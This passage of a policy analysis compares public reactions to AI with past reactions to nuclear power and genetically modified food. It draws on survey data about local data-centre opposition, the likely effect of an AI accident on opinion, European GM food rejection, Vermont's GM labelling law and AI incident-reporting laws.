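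Dread of AI explains little of the opposition to local data centres. Half of the opponents in a follow-up Gallup survey mentioned the use of resources such as water and energy, and others mentioned pollution, traffic or higher bills. Only a few gave reasons to do with AI itself. The University of Virginia's *Data Center Opinion Project* (2026) found that opponents' most common words were "water", "resources" and "environment". It also asked people who did not support a local data centre what one-time tax rebate would change their minds. The median answer was $10,000, though 22 per cent would accept only more than $1 million. Many people evidently see a data centre as a nuisance that money could make up for, rather than as a potential catastrophe.

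In the Annenberg survey, heavy AI users were almost as likely as non-users to oppose living near a data centre (60 per cent compared with 64 per cent). Similarly, some Americans who want more emphasis on nuclear energy oppose a plant in their own area.

Local opposition to data centres has already produced restrictions. *Coming to a county near you* (Aton, 2026) reported that by August 2026 most states had at least one city or county that had moved to pause construction. New York and Texas have paused permits for large data centres. In November, voters in 10 states decided 41 local ballot measures, and *Map shows how data center measures fared across 10 states* (Trapnell, 2026) reports that they backed restrictions or bans in all but one. Several Ohio towns banned only data centres that use more than 25 megawatts, while others banned them outright. *Data centers were on the ballot, and voters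 sent unmistakable message* (Betz, 2026) lists electricity costs, local control and the rapid expansion of AI infrastructure among voters' concerns.

Politicians have moved in the same direction. In a preliminary count, *Support for Data Center Regulation Gains Ground in 2026 Midterm Elections* (Data Center Watch, 2026) classified 78 per cent of the newly elected members of Congress as supporting regulation or restrictions on data centres. Only 16 per cent supported a ban or moratorium, and "regulation" here mostly concerns electricity, water and permits.

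Restrictions on data centres are a poor substitute for AI oversight. A town that rejects one may slow a company down or push it to build elsewhere, but the rejection doesn't lead anyone to test the company's systems. A moratorium might also end once developers agreed to pay for their own power, even if their AI had become more dangerous. Nuclear power was different because a local dispute over evacuation plans was about the danger of an accident.

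### What a major AI accident might do to opinion

If opinion on AI followed the nuclear pattern, it would shift sharply within weeks of an accident and then partly recover. If demand for regulation rose as much as opposition to new reactors did after Three Mile Island, the share of Americans who say the government has done too little to regulate AI would rise from 68 per cent to about 80 per cent at first, then settle near 75 per cent after nine months. These figures are only illustrative, because wanting fewer reactors is not the same as wanting more regulation.

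Support for stricter measures has more room to change. In September 2026, 30 per cent of Americans in the Quinnipiac University Poll wanted companies to stop developing powerful AI until someone could evaluate its safety. After the Three Mile Island accident in 1979, at least two-thirds of Americans approved of a temporary halt to new nuclear plants on similar terms, but only 15 to 20 per cent wanted to shut every plant. An AI accident could similarly make a conditional pause much more popular without persuading most people to support a permanent ban.

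The country where an AI accident happened would probably react most strongly, and people elsewhere might decide that conditions in their own country made them safe. That argument would be less convincing if the same AI model were running in both countries. People who already feared AI would see the accident as proof that nobody can control it, while those who liked AI might blame one careless company. A second accident could do more lasting damage than the first, as Chernobyl did to American support for nuclear power.

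This pattern comes from accidents that killed few people at once. Three Mile Island killed nobody, and Chernobyl killed about 30 people in the first few months, though radiation caused later deaths. Public opinion might not recover in the same way after an AI accident that killed thousands in a day.

Timing would matter more for AI than it did for nuclear power. Five months after Three Mile Island, supporters of new reactors had regained most of their lead, but the Nuclear Regulatory Commission could keep working on new requirements under its existing powers. After an AI accident, Congress would have to write, debate and pass a law while public alarm faded and companies argued that they had fixed the problem. A bill drafted before the accident would have a much better chance of passing.

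## Genetically modified food and AI compared

Genetically modified (GM) food shows that a public can turn against a technology that has had no accident comparable to Three Mile Island. Scientists have been able to insert a gene from an unrelated species into a crop plant since the 1980s, and American farmers began growing such crops on a large scale in 1996. Most scientists consider the food safe to eat. Yet by 1999 major British supermarkets were refusing to sell it, while Americans were eating it regularly, often without knowing.

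Dread and unfamiliarity alone cannot explain this difference. American respondents in Slovic's surveys placed DNA technology high on both factors, yet opposition stayed weak in the United States.

### Why the same crops met different receptions

GM food reached Europe at a bad time. In March 1996, after years of assuring the public that beef was safe, the British government announced that people had probably caught a fatal brain disease from cattle with bovine spongiform encephalopathy (BSE, or mad cow disease). The first large shipments of American GM soya arrived later that year, so regulators who had been wrong about beef had to vouch for the safety of GM soya. In *Science, Society and Public Confidence in Food Risk Management*, Frewer lists BSE and GM food together as subjects of public "cynicism about how food risks are managed".

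BSE is an incomplete explanation, though. Gaskell, Allum and colleagues (2004) report in *GM foods and the misperception of risk perception* that group discussions in ten European countries revealed strikingly similar doubts about GM food, including in Finland and Sweden, which had no BSE epidemic of their own. *The Regulation of GMOs in Europe and the United States*, a paper for a Council on Foreign Relations workshop, attributes much of the transatlantic difference to a broader change in how European politics dealt with risk.

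American agencies handled GM crops under existing laws. A company could often simply notify a regulator, and the agencies regarded an approved crop as substantially equivalent to an ordinary one. Congress therefore had no new law to debate, and the public had little occasion to hear about GM crops. Americans may have been calm about GM food more because they did not know about it than because they accepted it. IATP's *The Politics of Genetically Engineered Foods*, a critical account, cites a 1999 poll in which 62 per cent of Americans did not know that GM food was on sale. GM varieties covered 55 per cent of the country's soya acreage that year.

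News about GM food was hard to miss in Britain. Birks's *GM Foods* (2000) describes sensational headlines that peaked over ten days in February 1999, and major retailers that refused to stock GM products. Campaigners kept the subject in the news, and that July Greenpeace activists cut down a trial crop of GM maize in Norfolk. The supermarkets lost little by siding with the campaigners, because ordinary soya was still available and shoppers could not taste the difference.

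The European Union then stopped approving new GM products. No law declared a moratorium, but approval required the agreement of member governments, and enough of them withheld it. The Wilson Quarterly's *Regulating 'Frankenfoods'* dates this de facto moratorium to 1999 and reports that five of the 15 member states opposed even the new regulations that would have allowed it to end. The German foreign minister, Joschka Fischer, said that Europeans did not want GM food, whatever research showed. Approvals resumed in 2004, after the Union adopted strict rules on labelling and on tracing GM ingredients through the food chain.

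### What shoppers stood to gain

The first GM crops mostly resisted insects or tolerated weedkiller. Those traits helped farmers and seed companies but gave shoppers no obvious reason to want the food. People in the European discussion groups asked why anyone should change food that was already good and plentiful.

Gaskell and colleagues tested how much this mattered using a 1999 Eurobarometer, a European Commission opinion survey of about 1,000 people in each of 17 countries. They sorted respondents by whether they agreed that GM food "will bring benefits to many people" and whether they agreed that it "poses no risk to future generations".

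| Group | Share of respondents | View of GM food |
|---|---|---|
| See benefit and risk | 18% | 52% would encourage it |
| See benefit but no risk | 14% | 81% would encourage it |
| See risk but no benefit | 62% | 83% opposed it |
| See neither | 6% | Not analyzed |

Support for GM food was 29 points lower among people who saw both a benefit and a risk than among those who saw only a benefit. It was at least 35 points lower among people who saw only a risk than among those who saw both. Perceived benefit therefore mattered somewhat more than perceived risk. Across seven uses of biotechnology, usefulness and moral acceptability also predicted support considerably better than riskiness did.

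Gaskell and colleagues conclude that telling Europeans about the safety of GM food would do little good, because many had rejected it as pointless. That is probably right about the 62 per cent, but the risk question makes the group look larger than it was, because anyone who thought there might be a small risk to future generations had to disagree that there was none. An existing dislike of GM food could also have influenced both answers, as dislike of AI may influence how people rate it.

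The same survey shows that Europeans' attitudes to genetic engineering depended on how it was used. Gaskell, Allum and colleagues, in *Biotechnology and the European public*, found widespread opposition to GM food in much of Europe but favourable attitudes to medical uses, where the benefit was plain.

### Did the headlines raise perceived risk?

In *The Media and Genetically Modified Foods*, Frewer, Miles and Marsh (2002) measured British attitudes to GM food before, during and after the surge in media coverage in spring 1999. Their first survey is unusual because researchers rarely have data from just before a scare begins.

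Perceived risk rose with the coverage and fell afterwards, as the risk amplification framework predicts. The prediction could have failed, which partly answers the complaint that the framework fits any outcome. But perceived benefit fell and did not recover. Trust in food regulators did not change.

The lasting damage was therefore to people's sense that GM food was worth having. If perceived benefit matters as much as the Eurobarometer suggests, British opposition could have outlived the fear the headlines caused. A survey of perceived risk alone would have shown that the scare was over.

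The study cannot isolate the effect of press coverage because it had no comparison group that missed the coverage. Supermarkets were withdrawing GM products in the same months, and shoppers who noticed might reasonably have concluded that the products had little to offer. There were also campaigns and conversations about GM food during this period.

### What strong opponents know

Supporters of GM food have often blamed opposition on ignorance. In a Pew Research Center poll, 88 per cent of American scientists but 37 per cent of laypeople thought GM food safe to eat. Other researchers asked whether the strongest opponents know less than other people, and whether they realise it.

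In the main study, 501 American adults rated their opposition to and concern about GM food from 1 to 7, then rated how well they understood it. They also took a quiz of 15 true-or-false statements about science, such as whether electrons are smaller than atoms. Scores could range from −45 to 45, depending on whether each answer was right and how confident the participant was in it. Stronger opponents scored lower on the quiz but rated their understanding of GM food higher.

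Each additional point of opposition went with a quiz score 1.35 points lower and self-rated understanding 0.26 points higher. The most extreme opponents therefore scored about 8 points lower than the mildest on a quiz with a 90-point range, but rated their understanding about 1.6 points higher on a seven-point scale, which is a larger gap relative to the scale.

A near-repeat with 537 people gave almost identical results, and so did a study of gene therapy. In samples of about 500 people each in France and Germany, stronger opponents also thought they knew more, but their lower quiz scores were not statistically significant. The researchers suspected that these samples had missed a real effect, because an older Eurobarometer survey showed that stronger opponents knew less in 20 of 25 countries, including France and Germany. The correlation was −0.16 in France and −0.18 in Germany, so opposition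 accounted for only about 3 per cent of the variation in knowledge.

In *Are GM food opponents stupid?*, written for the campaign group GMWatch, Robinson (2019) questioned the evidence and complained that the work seemed to confirm the industry's low opinion of its critics. A fair objection to the quiz is that a person can be wrong about electrons and still know a good deal about seed patents, pesticides or the record of food regulators. The researchers had partly anticipated this by asking people for their main reason, and 73 per cent gave food safety or health. For those people, knowledge of genetics is clearly relevant, though it is not the same as knowing how well anyone had tested a particular crop.

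The result is hard to apply to AI. When the researchers ran the same test on climate change, they found no significant relation between opposing the scientific consensus and scoring badly, probably because political loyalty mattered more. There is no scientific consensus on catastrophic risk from AI, so nobody could mark a member of the public wrong for worrying about it.

### Labels in Vermont

Vermont was the only American state to put mandatory GM labels into effect. From 1 July 2016, packaged GM food there had to carry the words "produced with genetic engineering" or similar wording. Opponents of the law, including large scientific organisations, feared that a label would look like a warning. Supporters thought labelling would give people a sense of control and so reduce their concern.

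Kolodinsky and Lusk (2018), in *Mandatory labels can improve attitudes toward genetically engineered food*, used 7,871 survey responses to compare opinion in Vermont with opinion in the rest of the country, before and after the labels appeared. The rest of the country serves as an estimate of what would have happened in Vermont without labels, so if the gap between the two narrows once the labels appear, the labels are a plausible cause. The table gives average scores from 1 to 5, where higher means more opposed or more concerned.

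| Survey | Vermont | Rest of the US | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| March 2014 | 3.74 | 3.19 | 0.55 |
| March 2015 | 3.78 | 3.34 | 0.44 |
| March 2016 | 4.01 | 3.16 | 0.85 |
| November 2016 (labels) | 3.47 | 3.36 | 0.11 |
| March 2017 (labels) | 3.72 | 3.19 | 0.53 |

The average gap fell by 0.28 points after labelling. Kolodinsky and Lusk's preferred model also allows for each place's own trend. Opposition in Vermont had been rising, so this model measures the later surveys against a continued rise, which more than doubles the estimate to 0.59 points. They describe this as a 19 per cent fall in opposition. They calculated that percentage as though the scale started at zero instead of 1, and divided by the score after the fall instead of before it. The two estimates are about 7 and 15 per cent of the scale's range.

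The individual surveys support a more modest conclusion. By March 2017 the gap had returned to its 2014 level, so the whole effect depends on an unusually high reading just before the labels and an unusually low one four months after. The debate in Congress in early 2016 over whether to override Vermont's law may have temporarily raised opposition. Also, Vermonters were asked by telephone whether they opposed GM ingredients, while people elsewhere were asked online whether GM food worried them as a health hazard. The calculation removes any constant difference between the two questions, but events could still affect the two sets of answers differently.

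The study does show fairly well that the labels caused no lasting alarm, and the main objection to them was that they would. Nobody knows why opposition might have fallen. Kolodinsky and Lusk mention control and trust but did not measure either. In a Purdue University announcement by Wallheimer, Lusk guessed that people saw the label on brands they already liked and decided that the ingredients must be all right.

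Lusk's guess would also explain why labels had such different effects in Europe. Vermonters saw the labels on food that remained on sale. European retailers had largely removed GM ingredients from their own products before the strict labelling rules of 2003, and the rules gave them another reason to keep those ingredients out. Few European shoppers therefore saw a GM label on a food they liked and ate it anyway.

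### Europe's looser rules

European opposition to GM food persisted without any accident to sustain it. In the 2010 Eurobarometer, more than a decade after the British headlines and six years after approvals resumed, opponents still outnumbered supporters by about three to one.

More recent figures suggest that GM food now worries people less than many other food risks. The European Food Safety Authority's *Food safety in the EU* (2025) reports a Eurobarometer survey of 26,370 people in March and April 2025. In answer to an open question about food risks, 6 per cent mentioned GM organisms or biotechnology. When people chose their main concerns from a list of topics they had heard of, 25 per cent picked GM ingredients, which ranked ninth of 15, well behind pesticide residues at 39 per cent. Only 9 per cent picked newer biotechnology such as genome editing.

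These questions differ too much from those of 1999 and 2010 to measure any fall in concern. When people choose from a list, someone who dislikes GM food as much as ever may still pick microplastics instead. Bulgarians did pick GM ingredients more often than any other topic.

In June 2026 the European Union relaxed its law for some genetically engineered plants. The old rules date from 2001, and in 2018 the EU's Court of Justice held that they also covered newer methods such as genome editing, which changes a plant's DNA at a chosen place without necessarily adding anything from another species. The *Regulation on plants obtained by certain new genomic techniques and their products* (2026) exempts category 1 plants, which could also have arisen naturally or through ordinary breeding, from GM law. Their seed needs a label, but food made from them needs no GM label. Other plants produced with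 the covered techniques fall into category 2. They still need authorisation and GM labels, and member states can ban their cultivation.

The regulation keeps the old rules for crops with genes from unrelated species, the kind Europeans rejected in the 1990s. It also excludes herbicide-tolerant plants and plants engineered to produce a known insecticide from category 1. According to the European Commission, the regulation entered into force on 16 July 2026 but applies only from 17 July 2028, so gene-edited plants remain under the existing GM rules until then.

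Public concern was already low before the EU proposed looser rules. EFSA found that, apart from microplastics, the share of people picking each topic changed little between 2022 and 2025, and the Commission did not propose the new law until July 2023. The rules can't have reassured anyone yet, because no food has reached the shops under them. But low concern may have made the change easier without causing it. The regulation's stated reasons are that the old procedures were out of proportion to the risk, that laboratories often cannot tell an edited plant from a natural one, and that Europe needs hardier crops. Supporters also had benefits to advertise this time. The European Parliament's *New genomic techniques for plants to boost innovation in sustainable agriculture* (2026) mentions lower pesticide use and low-gluten wheat.

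Europe's calm about edited crops in 2026 may resemble America's calm about GM crops in 1999. Only 37 per cent of Europeans in the 2025 survey had heard of newer biotechnology such as genome editing, and among those who had, roughly a quarter picked it as a main concern. EUbusiness' *New GMOs* (2026) carried a statement accusing Parliament of abolishing minimum rights for consumers, farmers and breeders. If that complaint spreads once unlabelled products arrive in 2028, concern could rise after the rules have loosened.

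### Rejecting a product and regulating it

Concern about AI, like early concern about GM food, arose without a catastrophe. The European experience with GM food suggests that such concern may not fade by itself even if nothing goes wrong. GM food remained unpopular there for at least a decade without any disaster, whereas opinion on nuclear power partly recovered within months of Three Mile Island.

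AI gives people much more in return for its risks than genetically modified food did. Germans surveyed by Brauner and colleagues rated AI's benefits slightly below neutral on average, but far more people can name something AI does for them than could ever name a benefit they got from GM soya.

This may explain why the two publics ask for different things. Most Europeans in 1999 saw risk and no benefit in GM food, so they could simply refuse it, and shoppers wanted it off the shelves. People who see both risk and benefit have a reason to want a product made safer. Most Americans who worry about AI want testing and standards, and only a minority want development to stop. This also suggests that the European pattern could recur with local data centres, which bring noise and higher bills to people who see little benefit in having them nearby and who have often rejected them outright.

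European shoppers could refuse GM food more easily than people can refuse AI, because a few supermarket chains stood between farmers and the public. Once those chains dropped GM ingredients, the market shrank without any change in the law. AI has no such gatekeeper. Software companies add it to products people already use, and an employer or bank may save money by adopting it even if staff and customers object. People who want less AI therefore depend more on legislation than European shoppers did.

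The transatlantic divide over GM food has also largely disappeared with AI. Lundgren and Tallberg found hardly any difference between Americans, Britons and Germans in how far they thought AI requires regulation or how strongly they prioritised safety. One likely reason is that Americans know about AI. They ate GM food as an unseen ingredient, but they use chatbots by name, read about rogue agents and vote on data centres. Lack of public attention therefore can't keep Americans calm about AI as it could with GM food.

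### Would visible regulation reassure people about AI?

People can take a rule as a sign that a danger is under control or as a sign that a danger exists. The evidence on GM food is not strong enough to show which interpretation usually prevails. Europe's strict rules did not end opposition to GM food, but that opposition had led to the rules, and nobody can observe a Europe without them. Vermont provides a comparison. A visible rule there did no lasting harm to public opinion of GM food and may have briefly improved it.

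The closest equivalent for AI is a label on a product, such as a notice that AI wrote an article or that a customer is talking to a chatbot. Like the Vermont label, it lets people see what they are getting and choose something else. It could plausibly ease worries about fraud or misinformation in the same way. It is less useful to someone whose bank uses AI to assess every loan, because knowing about the system does not let them avoid it. No label gives anyone a choice about AI catastrophic risk, because people who never use a chatbot would be as exposed to a catastrophe as people who use one all day.

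A GM label discloses an ingredient that has usually caused no harm, whereas incident reports under the new state laws in California and New York disclose failures. If those reports become public and journalists cover them, people could hear about more AI failures even while the laws were making AI safer. Concern might rise for that reason alone, as the late disclosure of the Medicare breach raised it in Australia. But prompt reports could also build trust over time.

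New York's law takes effect on 1 January 2027, so pollsters could repeat the Vermont comparison with fewer flaws. They could ask New Yorkers and people in states without such a law the same questions, several times before that date and for at least a year after it. They would need to ask separately about concern and about support for further rules, because someone reassured by the law might worry less and still want the inspections to continue.
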